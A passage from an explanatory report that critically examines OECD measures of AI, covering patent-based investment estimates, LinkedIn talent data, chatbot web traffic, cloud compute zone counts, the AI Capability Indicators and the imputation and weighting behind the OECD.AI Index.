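| Poland | 0.405 | 29.3% | €14.8 billion | €13.9 billion |
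| Lithuania | 1.333 | 19.4% | €3.9 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Romania | 0 | 56.8% | €3.8 billion | €6.7 billion |
| Slovenia | 0 | 0% | €0.07 billion | €0.09 billion |

Lithuania's ratio of AI patents to ICT patents exceeds one because the OECD identifies the two groups by separate rules, so some AI patents are not counted as ICT patents. Used as a multiplier, the ratio would imply that Lithuania invested a third more in AI software than in all software. Romania's ratio of zero would imply that its firms and government bought no AI software or hardware. Ratios such as 1.333, 0.5 and 0.25 in the smaller countries suggest that they are based on a handful of patents, so one more application could change the estimate by hundreds of millions of euros.

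Patents are a poor guide to what firms buy, even in countries with many patents. The method assumes that if 15% of software patents concern AI, AI also accounts for 15% of the value of software on the market and 15% of what firms spend on it. But it uses each country's own patents, while a Romanian firm can buy AI software from an American supplier. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not capture imported services well. The patent data for the 2023 estimates also date from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

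The largest item, ICT specialists' pay, accounts for 39% of the EU total and depends on an even weaker substitute. No country-level count of AI specialists was available, so Fonteneau and colleagues used the number of university places on courses with AI content. As a result, more than half of Romania's ICT specialists count as AI specialists and none of Slovenia's do. The paper attributes Poland's high spending on such staff to outsourcing and its large technology workforce. Those could explain a large total ICT wage bill, but the AI share applied to it comes from university places. With the average EU share, Poland's €10.1 billion for this item would fall to about €5.4 billion.

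Fonteneau and colleagues tested the results by averaging the patent ratios with other indicators. The EU total fell by only 6%, which they took as support for the main estimate. The country results were much less stable, with Romania up by 77% and Lithuania down by 36%. They also published a range of €220 billion to €294 billion, calculated by raising and lowering each share by a percentage equal to its standard deviation across countries, so it is not a margin of error in the usual sense. For AI patents as a share of all patents, the standard deviation is about 0.02, so the estimates move by only about 2%, even though the share ranges from zero to 8.2% across countries. Estimates for items with small AI shares therefore look precise only because the shares are small.

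The method has advantages over venture data, because it covers public spending and established companies and lets readers trace each assumption, which also makes its faults easy to find. The results are presented as broad estimates, and as such they can support the finding that the United States invests far more than the EU, with €314 billion against €129 billion for research, hardware, software and telecommunications equipment. The exact ratio is less reliable, partly because American and European patent rules differ. The revised national accounts should provide a better basis, but Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates only by 2029 or 2030.

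### LinkedIn profiles

The OECD's Policy Observatory uses LinkedIn data to measure AI talent, including how common AI skills are and which countries AI workers move between. LinkedIn members list their own skills. Someone who has taken a weekend course can list machine learning, while an experienced researcher may not have updated her profile for years. The number of members who list AI skills can also rise because the term has become fashionable or because the site suggests it.

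LinkedIn membership is also uneven. Office workers who often change jobs have more use for a profile than electricians or civil servants, and in some countries people look for work on local sites. Dividing by the number of members corrects for LinkedIn's size in a country but not for who joins. Suppose two countries have equally large workforces and each gains 80 AI specialists with LinkedIn profiles. If one country has 800,000 members and the other 200,000, their net gains are 1 and 4 per 10,000 members. The second country appears four times as attractive, although both gained the same number of specialists. Migration figures also count a move only when the member changes the location on their profile.

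Fabo and Kurekova (2022), in a working paper for the International Labour Organization, group the remedies for unrepresentative online data into statistical techniques, narrower research questions and combinations of methods. Weighting can correct a sample with too many young graduates if official data show how many there are. Weighting works less well for AI talent because, as Fonteneau and colleagues found, countries lack direct counts of AI specialists. A narrower question is safer, such as how LinkedIn members with AI skills move between countries where most professionals have profiles.

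### Visits to chatbots

Web traffic is a more direct measure of AI use because it records visits instead of skills or money. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses estimates from Similarweb, a company that combines browsing data from a panel of millions of internet users with figures shared by websites and public information. The paper divides the number of people who visited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini each month by total population, counting anyone who visited more than one of them only once. The average share across members of the Global Partnership on AI, which includes OECD countries as well as India, Brazil and Singapore, rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026.

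This looks low beside the 36.8% of people who used generative AI in 2025 according to the OECD's survey database, a figure that ITIF, an American think tank on technology policy, has publicised. The measures differ in almost every respect:

| Source | Who is in the population | Period | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD survey database | survey respondents in OECD countries | 2025 | generative AI tools | 36.8% |
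| Eurostat survey | people aged 16–74 in the EU | previous three months | generative AI tools | just under 33% |
| OECD.AI, from Similarweb | people of all ages | monthly average, late 2025 | visits to three websites | 27% |

The difference in the populations covered could alone account for most of the gap. People aged 16 to 74 make up roughly three quarters of the population in many rich countries. If they were the only visitors, 27% of the whole population would equal 36% of that age group. Some younger and older people also use chatbots, so the real adjustment is smaller, but the unadjusted difference still means little.

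Other differences lower the web figure. It leaves out phone apps and AI built into other software, whereas a survey respondent might count the AI summary above a Google search. Someone who visits ChatGPT once in three months is a user in Eurostat's survey but appears in only one of the three monthly counts. The OECD.AI team argues that limiting the count to three services misses few people, because users of other chatbots almost always visit one of the three as well. This is less certain for employees who use only the Copilot assistant in their office software. Double counting could raise the figure, since a person with a phone and a work laptop may look like two visitors.

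The OECD.AI team compared its country estimates with Eurostat's survey and with estimates by Microsoft, and found correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 respectively. A correlation of 0.63 means that the two measures share about 40% of their variation between countries, so the web data show roughly which countries use chatbots more but cannot reliably rank countries with similar use. The higher correlation with Microsoft's estimates is weaker support than it seems, because Microsoft scales up its own usage data using assumptions about market share and internet access.

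The web data are most useful for following change within a country between surveys. In these data, use in Japan and Türkiye more than doubled during 2025, when the OECD's newest official figure for Japanese firms was from 2021. But even these trends can mislead, because measured use falls when people move from a chatbot's website to its app, even if they use the chatbot as much as before.

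## Computing power, AI capabilities and the OECD.AI Index

Some OECD figures are not based on samples. The OECD measures computing power by listing what cloud companies offer for rent, and rates what AI systems can do by asking experts to weigh the evidence. The OECD.AI Index combines 28 indicators of national AI policy and activity, including some based on the cloud list. These figures raise different questions from survey results: what the cloud list leaves out, how old the expert judgements are, and how missing country data are handled.

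### Counting cloud zones

AI compute means the chips, data centres and related infrastructure used to train and run AI systems. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) found that no country had data on its own AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it. It advised governments to plan for capacity, effectiveness and resilience.

The OECD began by measuring the public cloud, which is computing power that companies such as Google and Amazon rent out over the internet. Outsiders can see this part of computing capacity. In 2025 Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, counted the major providers' cloud regions, which are physical hubs of data centres, and grouped economies by the AI hardware those regions offered. The United States and China hosted nearly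 half of the regions equipped for AI, according to OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*.

The OECD has since automated the count and moved to a smaller unit, the availability zone. A region has one or more zones, and a zone may contain several data centres. Software queries the public interfaces of seven providers (Google, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba) and retrieves the chip models available in each zone. The OECD sorts the chips into four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train, adapt and run AI models, Tier 2 chips can adapt and run them, Tier 3 chips can only run them, and Tier 4 chips are unsuitable for AI. The OECD assigns each zone the tier of its best chip and adds up the zones in each country.

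The OECD warns that its data show whether a chip is available, but not how many there are, because providers don't disclose the numbers. Suppose one country's only cloud zone holds 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips and another's holds 100,000. Both would be recorded as having one Tier 1 zone, or 100% of their zones. If the first country then opened another zone with only older chips, its Tier 1 share would fall to 50%, even though its computing power had grown.

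The tiers are also coarse. Nvidia's A40, from 2020, is in the same tier as its far more powerful B300, from 2025. The OECD's published list puts Google's TPU v3 in both Tier 1 and Tier 2, so a zone whose best chip is a TPU v3 could fall into either.

The count leaves out data centres that companies build for their own use, and university and government supercomputers. If the second country's 100,000 chips belonged to an AI developer that rented none of them out, the country would have no Tier 1 zone. The OECD plans to add other cloud providers, including Huawei, CoreWeave and Oracle, but the count would still exclude private sites.

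The country totals also don't show who controls the chips or who uses them. An American company's zone in Chile counts as Chilean, even if most of its customers are in Brazil. A start-up in a country with no zones can rent chips abroad, so a count of zero doesn't mean that local firms lack access. Zone counts are most useful for legal questions, such as whether a hospital that must keep patient data in the country can rent suitable chips there.

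### Estimates from chip sales and electricity

The research group Epoch AI estimates quantities missing from the OECD's count. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), it used the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter to estimate growth. Sales include chips for private data centres, so this method covers much more of the world's capacity than a list of cloud zones.

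Epoch AI also estimates the power capacity of large data centres. Its September 2026 ranking put Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, first among operating sites, with about 946 megawatts for computing equipment. The American zone count excludes this site because xAI is not one of the OECD's seven providers.

Chip sales are a poor measure of national capacity because a company can buy chips through its American headquarters and install them in Ireland or Malaysia. Data centre estimates include locations, but a ranking of the largest sites is of little use to a country with 30 small ones. Power capacity also doesn't indicate how heavily the chips are used or where their users live.

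A mid-sized country can therefore use OECD data to learn which kinds of chips it has, and Epoch AI data to learn how fast the world's total computing power is growing, but neither source measures the country's own total. The OECD wants to add estimates of energy consumption and data centre capacity, which would help most where private sites are large.

### Nine abilities on five levels

In June 2025 the OECD introduced the AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI systems against human abilities. Six of the nine scales cover thinking and communication: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; critical thinking and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking); and knowledge, learning and memory. The other three cover vision, the manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. The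 OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the release.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes scales on which tasks get harder in distinct steps from Level 1 to Level 5. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as the retrieval behind Google Search. At Level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The middle levels often have benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but the higher levels often have no adequate test. Experts fill such gaps with their own judgement and also draw on competitions and studies of individual systems.

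The rating on each scale is the highest level at which the best current AI performs reliably, so a single impressive demonstration is not enough. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reported that language, for instance, received level 3, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the example of current performance. All nine ratings were between level 2 and level 3.

### Ratings from November 2024

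The OECD settled the ratings in November 2024, so they were seven months old on publication and are now two years old. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the leading models at the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks into one scale, has that model as one of its two fixed points. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations that uses the index, gives the fixed points as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. In November 2026 *The Epoch Brief* reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The best models are therefore more than twice as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 was.

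Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year, according to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual report. In December 2026, Anthropic published a proof that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics, according to a report that month on the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras. One of Anthropic's internal models found the proof.

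Level 2 or 3 probably no longer describes the best AI at problem solving, but these results can't show what the new rating should be. A proof shows what a model can do at its best, while the OECD rates what it does reliably, and no formula converts benchmark scores into OECD levels. Epoch's scale covers coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent. It doesn't measure physical tasks such as folding laundry, and the OECD's ratings for manipulation and robotic intelligence may be less outdated.

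Outdated ratings can also affect other OECD work. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares AI capabilities with the abilities each occupation needs, and treats a smaller gap as higher potential exposure to AI. If a job needs level 4 problem solving and AI is rated at level 3, the gap is one level, but there is no gap if AI has since reached level 4. Exposure estimates based on the November 2024 ratings will probably understate how close AI has come to the abilities needed in office and technical jobs.

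The OECD planned the first update of the indicators for early 2026, along with a panel of experts who would answer monthly surveys. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and listed keeping them up to date as one of the project's two priorities for 2026.

### When the tests run out

Once most models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer show which of them is better. The natural response is to use harder tests, but tests are scarcest at the OECD's higher capability levels. Unless new tests are developed in time, the OECD's ratings will therefore depend more on expert judgement as AI improves. The OECD planned to hold a workshop in 2026 on which tests to develop, and to start developing them in 2027.

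Experts can disagree about the same evidence. If six out of ten place AI at level 3 and four place it at level 4, publishing a single level makes the panel look the same as a unanimous one. The OECD could fix this by publishing the full spread of answers from the planned surveys.

AI is also hard to compare with humans because people differ so much. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of "human-level" AI depend on the benchmark and on which people took it, often a small or convenient sample, and proposes tying each level to the share of people who can perform at it. The paper doesn't discuss the OECD's scales, but the criticism applies to them, since the OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Level 3 in vision and level 3 in creativity may therefore represent quite different achievements.

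The OECD argues that human abilities change little, so scales based on them keep their meaning even as benchmarks are replaced. An education minister can understand these scales without knowing benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Separate scales also show that AI can be strong in one area and weak in another. These are good reasons to keep the scales fixed for years, but they don't justify leaving AI's ratings on them unchanged for as long.

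### How the OECD.AI Index combines 28 indicators

In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published *The OECD.AI Index*, a technical paper on a composite index, which combines many rescaled and weighted indicators into one score. The Index assesses how far countries have carried out the OECD's Recommendation on AI. It has five components, one for each of the Recommendation's policy areas: research and development, infrastructure, policy environment, jobs and skills, and international co-operation. Each component is divided into sub-components with one or more indicators.

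The OECD first makes the 28 indicators comparable across countries and fills in missing values. It then puts the indicators on a common scale, weights them and adds them up. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, reprinted the 2024 component scores for France and the United States and calculated the median for all 38 OECD countries:

| Component | France | United States | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
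| Research and development | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.345 |
| Infrastructure | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.490 |
| Jobs and skills | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.390 |
| Policy environment | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.440 |
| International co-operation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.590 |

With equal weights, these scores would average 0.66 for the United States and 0.54 for France. The United States would stay ahead under almost any weighting, because it leads clearly on three components and trails by only 0.01 on one. Weights matter much more when comparing two countries with different strengths, such as one that leads in research and another that leads in policy.

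A government can learn more from the component scores than from the average. France's policy score is well above the median while its jobs and skills score is exactly the median, which might prompt the government to look at training. But the scores are relative, so 0.71 for policy and 0.39 for skills don't mean France has done 71% of the work in one area and 39% in the other.

The OECD says the Index is "not intended as a country ranking" and advises caution in comparing scores from year to year, since the indicators and data may change. Newspapers and ministries can still rank countries by score, and a government whose rank has risen has little reason to repeat the warning. The ranking would also omit China, which is not an OECD member.

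### One missing number

Twenty-eight indicators for 38 countries make 1,064 values a year, and some are bound to be missing. Filling these gaps with estimates is called imputation, and the choice of estimate can change a country's rank.

Countries A and C have complete data and average scores of 0.540 and 0.530. Country B scores 0.55, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.50 on four equally weighted components and has no data for the fifth.

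| How B's missing score is filled | Value used | B's average | B's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of B's other four scores | 0.563 | 0.563 | 1st |
| Average of similar countries | 0.440 | 0.538 | 2nd |
| Median of all countries | 0.390 | 0.528 | 3rd |
| Zero | 0.000 | 0.450 | 3rd |

B can rank first, second or third even if its policies don't change. Leaving the gap empty is still a choice, because averaging the four known scores gives the same result as the first row.

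The example exaggerates the usual effect, since a country is more likely to lack one indicator than a whole component. If all 28 indicators had equal weight, replacing 0.390 with 0.563 for one indicator would raise the total by only about 0.006. The effect is larger if weights are equal at each level of the Index and the missing indicator is the only one in its sub-component. In a component with two sub-components, that indicator would carry a tenth of the total weight, and the same change would add 0.017, which would still reorder only countries with close scores.

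The OECD calculated the Index for 2023 and 2024 and checked its robustness and sensitivity, according to NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2026), a notice from Ukraine's national repository of academic texts. Such checks involve repeating the calculation with other reasonable methodological choices to measure how much countries' results change.

Independent auditors tested how imputation affected a different index, the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), by comparing the imputed results with a version that replaced every missing value with zero. Most countries' ranks changed little, but the auditors could not rule out that the results for Antigua and Barbuda and for Palestine reflected the imputation method more than actual policy. OECD countries generally have better statistics than these two, so imputation probably distorts the OECD's Index less. Showing which of a country's values are estimates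 would still help readers.

Robustness checks can't correct flaws in the indicators themselves. The Index draws on OECD.AI data, which include a LinkedIn-based measure of AI hiring relative to all hiring. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* that this measure can rise simply because other hiring has fallen.

### Why AI indexes disagree

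Several other organisations rank countries on AI, and their results often conflict. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared five indexes and found an average correlation of 0.47 between pairs. Adding two newer indexes lowered the average to 0.33. The comparison predates the OECD.AI Index but included the OECD's older Going Digital indicators, which cover digital policy in general.

The correlation between the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of government readiness and the International Monetary Fund's index of preparedness was 0.93, but it was only 0.05 between Going Digital and an index by the media company Tortoise that emphasises start-ups and investment. Across the indices, the United States' best and worst ranks were four places apart, compared with 31 for China and 61 for India.

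Part of this spread arises because the indices cover different numbers of countries. Stanford's index ranks 36 countries and Oxford Insights' more than 180, so a country in 36th place is last in Stanford's but in the top fifth of Oxford Insights'. Levy Yeyati avoids this problem by correlating scores instead of ranks, though he notes that differences in coverage and timing may still lower the correlations.

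The indexes also measure different things. In *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, a review of nine indexes, Puerta Pereira shows that the IMF's index includes fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post. These may help a country adopt digital technology but are weak indicators of AI capability. Tortoise's index uses 122 indicators, many unrelated to AI, and unlike Stanford's, it does not let readers change the weights. Even the choice between totals and amounts per person can change which countries lead. In Stanford's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), Singapore joins the leaders once the indicators are adjusted for population.

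The indexes' different aims don't fully explain their disagreement. When Levy Yeyati compared only their scores for innovation and research, the average correlation was still 0.58. He blames vague definitions, data that miss informal innovation, slow updates, the use of the same measures for very different economies, and governments that "invest for the index". A government can publish an AI strategy within months, while helping small firms use AI takes years, so an index that rewards strategies encourages governments to publish them instead.

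The OECD.AI Index avoids some of these faults. The OECD states what the Index measures, uses AI-specific data where it can, and so far compares only its own members, which are more alike than the 174 countries in the IMF's index. But AI-specific data are newer and less tested than counts of telephone lines. The Index could also create the incentive that worries Levy Yeyati, because it is meant to assess whether governments have followed the OECD's own recommendations. A high policy score shows that a country has adopted the kinds of measures the OECD advises, but judging whether they worked requires separate evidence on firms, workers and public services.
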